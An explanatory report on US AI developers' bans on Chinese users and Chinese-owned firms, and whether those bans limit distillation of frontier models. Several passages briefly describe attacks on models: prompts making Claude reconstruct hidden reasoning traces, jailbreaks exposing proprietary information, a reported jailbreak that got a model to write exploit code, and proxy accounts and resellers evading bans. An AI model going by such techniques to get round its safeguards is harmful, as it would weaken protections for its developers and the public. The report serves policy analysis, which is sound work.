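# Bans on Chinese AI labs' use of US frontier models, and how well they have limited capability transfer

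## What distillation is and what an access ban is meant to prevent

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. An access ban is a company or government rule that bars a group of users from a model service. The main US developers bar users in China from their frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models), and Anthropic also bars Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. One purpose of these bans is to keep Chinese AI labs from distilling the models.

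The US developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese labs of distilling all four model families (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM). DeepSeek is the best known abroad, because its R1 model unsettled US markets in January 2025.

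Many Chinese firms publish open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that most top American models are closed. Customers can use them only through a subscription or an API.

### How answers become training data

An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive its answers. A request and its answer together are called an exchange. The customer receives text but has no access to the model's weights. Most businesses only use the answers, but a lab that wants training data writes a program to send thousands of questions, store the answers and discard the bad ones. The lab then trains its own model on the rest.

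AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because the lab pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer many times.

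Suppose one question in such a file asks for a program that finds the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. For the list 4, −7, 3, 5, −2, the answer is 8, from 3 and 5. A weak model may write a program that adds up every possible run. That works, but a list of a million numbers has about 500 billion runs. The stronger model's answer first explains a method that goes through the list once. At each position, it keeps the best sum of a run ending there, which is either the current number alone or the current number plus the previous best. On the sample list this gives 4, −3, 3, 8, 6, and the largest is 8. A few lines of code follow. The lab stores the question with the explanation, called the reasoning trace, and the code, which is the final answer, and the weaker model learns from both.

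The weaker model then goes through the stored text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token the stronger model wrote more likely. If the weaker model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as −Σ log p(y, r | x), where x is the question, r the trace, y the answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. One example teaches the model almost nothing, but over many thousands of different problems it gets better at finding the quick method for problems that weren't in the file.

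Engineers call this step supervised fine-tuning. It is part of post-training, which comes after the first large pass over text and trains a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

The effect of distillation can be large. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model write 1.2 million reasoning traces for 22,000 programming problems, then trained a small Nvidia model on the traces. The small model's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, whose problems they had kept out of the training data, rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The DeepSeek teacher scored 55.3%. A much larger Nvidia model, trained on fewer traces, improved only from 45.5% to 50.7%, which the team attributes to its stronger start. In this case a US company distilled a Chinese model, rather than the reverse.

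In the run-of-numbers example, most of what can be learned is in the trace, because the code alone does not show how to arrive at it. US providers therefore tend to hide traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that OpenAI does not show them by default and that Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. A distiller can still ask for a reconstruction of the reasoning. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. The reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

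APIs also don't provide the data needed for distillation in its older, stricter sense, which dates from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In that version, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, including the probabilities of words the teacher did not choose. Lambert points out that this is impossible through an API, and prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data". A lab that owns the teacher can use the stricter method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merges them by training one student to match their probabilities.

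### Uses that copy no answers

A stronger model can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the run-of-numbers problem, a computer can score the code by running it on test lists. A research report has no such test, so labs have another model mark it against a checklist. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models to write the checklists, with 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine or science. The marking can be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score a small Qwen model's answers through 50 steps of training, for about $12 in total. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before slipping back.

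The student in such a run receives only scores from the grader, not text, and it may not need many scores from the strong model. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that a strong judge was too slow and costly for large-scale training, so the lab used a strong model's scores to train a smaller judge, which then supplied most of the rewards. A small number of exchanges with a strong model is therefore weak evidence that a lab gained little from it. But grading through a banned service is awkward in practice. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that the scores fed a live training run, given how widely the access was spread.

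A lab's engineers can also use the stronger model as a coding tool. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. This is not distillation under the definition above, because no model trains on the output, but an access ban still forbids it. The lab gains engineering time, which may lead to better training software or faster experiments, and comparing the two companies' models could not reveal that benefit.

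### Distillation, stolen weights and the law

US officials and companies often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026) objects in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller does not break into a developer's systems or download weights or source code. The difference is practical as well as legal. Someone who steals the weights can run the whole model the same day, while a distiller has only text and still needs chips to train its own model. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

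Distillation is also common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it legitimate and says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Labs also distil each other's models. Sokhansanj cites Musk's courtroom admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. The three US security agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in itself. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote China's Ministry of Commerce calling distillation a neutral practice that US companies also use, and the American complaint a double standard.

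Distillation is not in itself illegal, AsiaOne reports. Sokhansanj doubts that copyright, patents or trade secrets cover a model's ordinary answers, which any account holder can obtain. However, OpenAI's contract terms limit the use of outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's do much the same. Labs run a more serious legal risk if they use false identities and tricks to get around a cut-off, which could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

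Those contract terms differ from an access ban, although public debate tends to conflate them. The terms restrict what customers do with a model's answers, while a ban restricts who can be a customer. A start-up in California that trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks the terms but doesn't violate an access ban. An accountant in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet evades the ban, even though no distillation is involved.

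### What the bans are for

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the fullest account of a company's motives. The first is to prevent military and intelligence use. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, so a service that a subsidiary builds on Claude might help the Chinese state. The company later added that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that releasing such models with open weights would spread the danger further.

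Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in favour of sanctions, supports the worry about military use by citing the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that found dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts show that the army uses DeepSeek, but not how much of DeepSeek's ability came from US models.

Access bans also have a commercial aim. In a memo to Congress reported by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US labs. Just Security explains that US labs spend billions on training and hope to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees, which becomes harder if a rival extracts the same abilities and gives them away. The companies that make this argument would profit from winning it, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to examine their figures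 closely.

The remaining aim concerns chips. According to Chan, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and again in 2023. A further rule has required licences since 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of US computing power in data centres abroad.

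Distillation weakens limits on chip exports because each answer from a US model gives a Chinese lab the result of computing it did not have to do. Lambert describes APIs as one of the few ways a lab short of chips can get more computing, and thinks reaching a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, adds that if distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress, that progress is poor evidence that the chip limits have failed.

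A ban can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. For example, it might slow a Chinese lab's next model but do nothing about an army that has already downloaded the last one. The commercial and chip aims depend on limiting capability transfer, meaning the part of a model's ability that its developer gained from another developer's model. The military aim depends on this only partly, because a military contractor that uses Claude for its work defeats the ban without training a model.

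### Five questions for judging a ban

Whether a ban limits capability transfer depends on the answers to five questions, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. For example, a strict rule may go unenforced, and a small leak may help the lab that gets it more than a large one would.

1. **Does the ban cover the user?** A location-based ban depends on where the user is, and an ownership-based ban on who controls the user's company. A Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore can escape the location-based kind.
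2. **Is it enforced?** A provider can refuse only the users it recognises, and resellers known as transfer stations pass requests from China to US models through servers abroad.
3. **How much output still gets through?** The public counts come mostly from the providers, who can count only the exchanges they have traced to a lab.
4. **How much does that output improve a model?** Even Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that this is hard to measure from outside. It expects the gain to vary with the skill the lab is after and with the lab's ability to work the data into its own training.
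5. **Would the capability gap differ without the ban?** The capability gap is the distance between the best US and the best Chinese models, in test points or in months. It can narrow because Chinese engineers do good work and widen because they lack chips, with or without a ban. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank study that is highly critical of the Chinese labs, warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

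## Establishing whom each company bars

In the earliest access bans, companies listed the countries where they sold their products rather than the ones they barred. In 2023 Anthropic opened its Claude 2 chatbot to 95 countries. The list in VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada* omits China, but it also omits Canada, so absence from the list did not necessarily mean that Anthropic saw a country as a threat. Anthropic has since added Canada. Its current list, in *Where can I access Claude?*, includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

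OpenAI takes the same approach. Its *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where the API is available, and China is not among them. Anyone who uses the service from an unlisted place, or offers access to it there, risks losing their account, so the rule covers resellers as well as users. OpenAI publishes no list of excluded countries and doesn't have to explain why a place is missing from the supported list.

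A developer's country list is of little use if the developer also sells its model through another company's cloud and that company ignores the list. Anthropic addressed this early. Its terms for Claude on Google's cloud restrict both the customer and the customer's own users to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024). Under these terms, a Shanghai company could not buy Claude through Google instead, and a Singapore company could not offer an app built on Claude in Shanghai.

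### OpenAI's block of July 2024

In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed API users in unsupported places, including China, to tell them that it would block their traffic from 9 July. OpenAI already did not support China, but many Chinese developers had built products on its models, often by connecting through a virtual private network or a server abroad. They had two weeks to move to another model or find a more reliable way around the block.

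Within days, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Zhipu were offering free usage and help switching to their own models. So one immediate effect of the block was to send customers to Chinese labs, including two that US agencies later accused of distillation.

The block also applied only to OpenAI's own API. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models separately through its Azure cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use models that ran in data centres outside the country. A Chinese company with a suitable Azure contract could therefore keep using GPT models after 9 July. The block probably affected small developers more than large companies, even though large companies are more likely to have the chips and engineers to make use of distilled data.

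### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic acknowledged on 4 September 2025 that companies from China and other restricted regions were still accessing Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It responded by banning companies according to who owns them.

Anthropic's rule covers companies and organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a region where it does not sell, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Press reports tended to mention only the 50% threshold, which is easier to apply than "control". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), for example, described a ban on majority-owned companies. The announced ban is broader, because majority ownership is only one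 case that it "includes".

The ban applies to a Singapore firm if a company in Shenzhen directly owns 51% of it. A stake of exactly 50%, as in an equal joint venture, does not exceed the threshold, so whether the ban applies depends on who controls the firm.

Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company a 36% economic interest in the software firm, well under the threshold. But the Shenzhen company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's other owners, so in practice the Shenzhen company controls the software firm. The announcement doesn't say how to calculate indirect ownership. Its stated purpose is to catch firms subject to Chinese control, which suggests that the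 software firm is barred.

The threshold depends on where the owner has its headquarters, not on where it is incorporated or the nationality of its shareholders. A group run from Beijing but registered in the Cayman Islands still counts as Chinese, even if most of its investors are American. The threshold is worded only for companies as owners, so if a Chinese citizen personally owns all of a Singapore firm, the 50% test does not clearly apply, although the general wording on control might. It is also unclear how Anthropic would treat a Chinese start-up that actually moved its headquarters to Singapore.

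The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times as saying the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others. The ban also covers companies that use Claude through a cloud service.

In its announcement, Anthropic treated distillation as a secondary concern, after military and intelligence use. It wrote that barred firms could "also potentially" use Claude to advance their own AI development and then compete with American companies worldwide. The rule is therefore broader than an anti-distillation measure would need to be. For example, it would apply to a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Thailand that uses Claude to answer guests' emails.

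Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. That is wrong, since OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China fourteen months earlier, but Anthropic's focus on owners was new. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer, made a narrower claim than Semafor's in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), calling the ban the first formal and public one of its kind by a major US AI company.

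An Anthropic executive put the new rule's effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). If that is about right, the old rule had let Chinese-controlled companies buy a good deal of Claude, much of it presumably through offices in countries on the list. The figure does not separate ordinary business use from purchases by AI labs.

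Anthropic raised the subject again in February 2026, during its dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up hundreds of millions of dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic cuts off CCP-linked firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic was defending its national security record at the time, so it had a strong reason to emphasize the loss. It did not publish a breakdown of the sum on either occasion, so outsiders cannot check it.

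### Is Anthropic the only one?

In July 2026 the Chinese authorities warned of security risks in older versions of Claude Code. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the product, which is nevertheless popular with Chinese developers (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). The same month, Anthropic claimed to be the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms everywhere.

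OpenAI's published country rules are consistent with the claim. They depend on where a customer is and, as the cases below show, where the payment comes from, so neither test excludes a customer for having a Chinese parent company. Google's published list of regions for its Gemini API also omits mainland China. If Anthropic is right, neither Google nor xAI has an ownership rule like Anthropic's.

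But a country list doesn't show whether a company refuses Chinese-owned customers in practice. A sales team can turn away a customer the list allows, and a company can have an internal policy on Chinese-owned customers without announcing it. The claim is better supported if it is limited to public rules, since Anthropic has announced a ban based on ownership, while OpenAI's public country rules are based on location. Anthropic is not well placed to know whether OpenAI, Google or xAI privately refuses some Chinese-owned customers.

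Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for API customers and businesses, requires customers to comply with a separate document, the Supported Regions Policy. The body of the contract does not include the 50% threshold. Anthropic can change the contract with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes, so in practice it can tighten its ban without negotiating.

### The clause on competing models

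The same contract bars commercial customers, whatever their country or industry, from accessing Anthropic's services to build a competing product, which includes training competing AI models. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the services, or help anyone else do any of these things. Anthropic can approve exceptions to the ban on competing products.

The clause binds every customer because it is part of the contract, which customers accept no later than their first use of the service. It applies regardless of nationality or ownership because its purpose is to protect Anthropic's business from any competitor.

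The word "competing" is ambiguous. A general chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude, but a small model that only sorts insurance claims probably does not. The wording for personal accounts is stricter. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid the development of competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a literal reading, a student who trains a hobby model on answers from a personal account breaks the terms, even if the model does not compete with Claude. The same terms prohibit data harvesting, account sharing and, with a few exceptions, access by script, so a lab that ran thousands of automated personal accounts would break several rules.

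Commercial customers own the answers they receive, provided they comply with the contract. This is compatible with the ban on training, which restricts the purpose for which a customer uses the service. If a reseller collects Claude's answers and sells them to a lab in Hangzhou, the reseller has broken its contract by helping a third party. But the lab may never have signed a contract with Anthropic, in which case the contract's terms do not bind it.

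The penalties are also limited. Anthropic can suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the clause, but suing for damages is less promising. The commercial contract caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and excludes lost profits. On a plain reading, a lab that spent $200,000 on Claude in that period and used the answers to train a rival would owe Anthropic at most $200,000 for breach of contract. A court might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate fraud, since the cap holds only as far as the law permits, and Anthropic could still seek an order to stop the conduct. Personal users have no such cap and agree to cover Anthropic's losses from any breach, so on paper a student training a hobby model faces greater liability than a lab.

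### Four customers

The table compares whether each company's public rules would allow four example customers to use its models for ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid all four from using their models to train a competing one.

| Company | Start-up in Beijing | Singapore subsidiary, wholly owned by a Chinese parent | Singapore firm, 40% Chinese-owned | Chinese engineer living in Singapore, personal account |
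|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No: location and ownership | No: ownership | Unclear: depends on who has control | Yes, with a phone number from a supported country |
| OpenAI | No: location | Yes, if it uses and pays for the service from supported countries | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, with a payment method from a supported country |
| Google and xAI | No: location | Yes, if Anthropic's claim of July 2026 is right | Yes, if Anthropic's claim is right | Probably yes |

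All four companies bar the Beijing start-up because of its location. Their rules differ if the start-up rents a server in Singapore and runs its software there. OpenAI bans access from outside its listed countries. The server is in one of those countries, but the people who wrote the software and read the results are not. OpenAI would presumably treat this as evasion, although its wording does not address the case directly. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control wherever their servers are, so it does not need to decide where the access takes place.

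An ownership rule makes the most difference for wholly owned subsidiaries. Before September 2025, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group could use Claude because Singapore was on Anthropic's list of supported countries. It no longer can, whatever its size or line of business, because its parent's 100% stake exceeds the ownership threshold.

OpenAI's country rule still allows the subsidiary access, but the subsidiary must not pass that access on to colleagues in China. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers who pay by a method from an unlisted country will lose access, so the subsidiary could be blocked if its head office in Beijing paid the bill with its own card. The country rule covers access to the service but does not cover where the answers go afterwards. If the subsidiary saved 100,000 answers and emailed the file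 to Beijing, only the clause on competing models would prohibit distillation, and OpenAI would have to learn what happened to the file to apply that clause.

A 40% Chinese stake is below Anthropic's threshold, but whether the firm can use Claude also depends on who holds the other 60%. If a Japanese company holds it all, that company can outvote the Chinese one, and the firm should normally be able to use Claude. If hundreds of small investors hold it, the Chinese company may win most votes in practice, and it may also have the right to appoint the board. In that case, the general ban on firms under Chinese control could well apply.

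A second Chinese shareholder could also affect whether a company is barred. If one Chinese company holds 40% and another holds 15%, companies headquartered in China together own 55%. The announcement refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, so the natural reading is that their stakes are added together.

Anthropic's commercial contract also supports a broad reading. It incorporates the Supported Regions Policy, and one of its last clauses states that the word "including" is "not limiting". A customer who argued that 40% is automatically safe would be relying on a number that Anthropic gave only as an example. The firm can't be sure of its position from the public wording and would do well to ask before building a product on Claude. None of this matters under OpenAI's country rule, because the firm is in Singapore, which is on OpenAI's list.

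Neither company's public account rules bar people for being Chinese citizens. Anthropic's ownership rule covers companies and organisations, so an individual is subject to its list of supported countries. According to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, a user of the Claude website must be physically in a supported place and have a phone number from one. An engineer who moves from Shenzhen to Singapore can therefore sign up after getting a local number. An engineer who signs up before leaving risks a ban, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for one.

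A visit home causes trouble with either company. The engineer may not use Claude while in China. OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns of login problems in unsupported regions, which can continue after the traveller returns to a supported country. OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cookies or trying another browser. The errors show that OpenAI's checks rely on signs of location, which can lead them to block a permitted user or admit a barred one.

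The hardest version of the case is an engineer who works for a Chinese lab's Singapore office and uses a personal Claude account to fix the lab's code. The engineer is in a supported place and has a valid phone number, but the employer is barred and benefits from the service through its employee. The ownership rule is presumably meant to prevent this, but the announcement deals with organisations as customers and does not explain how the rule applies to an employee's own account. The consumer terms forbid both lending the account to a colleague in Shanghai and using the answers to train the lab's next model, although to Anthropic, work on the lab's code can look much like work on the engineer's own.

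## Establishing what governments have added

Country lists and Anthropic's ownership rule are company policy. Anthropic could in principle reopen Claude to Shanghai by rewriting its Supported Regions Policy. The US Commerce Department has long held that a foreign customer's use of software on an American server is not an export, so a developer that sells a model's answers through an API has not needed an export licence. Commerce departed from this position for 18 days in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners.

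### Chips, weights and answers

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The controls cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Shipping an Nvidia processor to Shenzhen is plainly an export, and sending a model's weights there probably is too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule with specific controls on weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and in May 2025 announced plans to rescind it.

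Export controls apply less clearly to answers from an API. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending at the end of June 2026, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today, although legislators sometimes write a bill only to clarify existing law.

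The legal argument depends on what counts as a "release". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Claude's customers see its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

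Commerce could reply that selling a model's answers releases the technology if a lab can use enough of them to reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review casts doubt on this by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. An engineer can work back from object code to source code with a lot of effort, yet the rule on releases to foreign nationals in the United States leaves object code out. The case for treating distillation as a release is arguably weaker still, because a distiller never recovers the original weights. But the object-code exception applies to releases inside the United States, so the comparison is less help to a company that sells to customers in Shanghai.

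Harvard Law Review credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another theory, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled product. An answer explaining how to build a restricted component could then need a licence. A program that finds the largest sum in a list, which is closer to most of what a distiller collects, would not.

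### Remedies against a user who breaks the terms

For most models, then, a provider has to rely on general laws against hacking and theft, and on a contract that the lab may never have signed.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) judges that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets, are probably not enough against large, coordinated, state-linked campaigns. Just Security considers the computer-fraud law a more direct fit than trade-secret law, but prosecutors who charged engineers in China would have little prospect of bringing them to trial.

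In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. His request suggests that such a breach is not clearly a crime in itself under existing law. Until Congress acts, a provider's most dependable remedy is to close the violator's account.

### The White House memorandum

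On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. Asia Times reported that he accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US frontier models. The memorandum describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts that helped the distillers avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that exposed proprietary information.

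The number of accounts is similar to the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic had counted two months earlier. Kratsios said the accusation was based on information the government holds, but some of that information may well have come from the companies. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of what the White House believes but weaker evidence of how much distillation took place.

Kratsios objected to covert, large-scale extraction, not to distillation as such. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese account, acknowledges that the memorandum treats legitimate distillation as an essential part of the AI industry and takes a softer line on open-source developers.

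According to The Next Web, the memorandum commits the government to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with US AI companies and to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. The government also promises to help companies coordinate their defences. Fudan University describes information-sharing as a requirement on the private sector as well as the government. That probably overstates the memorandum's force. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) records that Kratsios addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies, so it does not by itself oblige companies such as Google and xAI to report suspicious accounts or turn away Chinese-owned customers.

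The companies had already begun to cooperate without being ordered to. Earlier in April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

NSTM-4 is also vague about penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement it and for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The State Department followed up on NSTM-4 by telling US diplomats around the world to raise distillation with their host governments, according to a cable seen by Reuters that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

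### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

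The order restricted access by nationality, whereas companies' own rules had used location and ownership. It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, but exempted US citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic kept selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

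As written, the order was looser than Anthropic's ownership rule in one respect. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations define a foreign company as one incorporated outside the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group would apparently not be foreign under that definition, although many of its employees might be. Anthropic's rule bars such a subsidiary because its parent is Chinese.

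Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to chip and chip-equipment exporters about particular customers in China. It had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

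Officials gave a different reason in private. One told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but US government testers also judged its safeguards extremely strong.

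Neither the military-intelligence ground nor the jailbreak report concerned distillation. Harvard Law Review raises distillation only as an argument Commerce might make later to defend its claim that access is an export.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let approved US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) records that Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

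By then Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company filed its complaint on 23 June. The withdrawal left open whether access can be an export, and lawyers disagree about that. Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the authority plausible and the facts unclear. If access can be an export, BIS could require a licence for any model it considers dangerous without waiting for Congress.

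The episode is a poor test of whether a legal ban limits capability transfer. Anthropic already barred users in China and Chinese-owned companies, so the order excluded few additional Chinese customers, and a lab that reached Claude through a reseller could have kept collecting answers from Opus 4.8. The episode does show how hard it is to apply a rule that depends on a fact the provider can't check.

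### Bills, blacklists and sanctions

The main distillation bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the bill would do the following:

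- direct the government to assess foreign attempts to extract the abilities of closed American models
- create a public list of the organisations responsible, called the AI Model Extraction Attackers List
- authorise the government to put those organisations on Commerce's trade blacklist, the Entity List, and to impose sanctions on them

These provisions would punish distillers but would not write the companies' country lists into law. The bill covers only closed-source models, so it would not apply to a Chinese lab that trained on the answers of an open-weight American model. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale extraction but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

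Despite the committee's unanimous support, the bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. A few days later, a joint report from two House committees recommended that the United States "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

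Congress was moving faster on chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main bill would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months.

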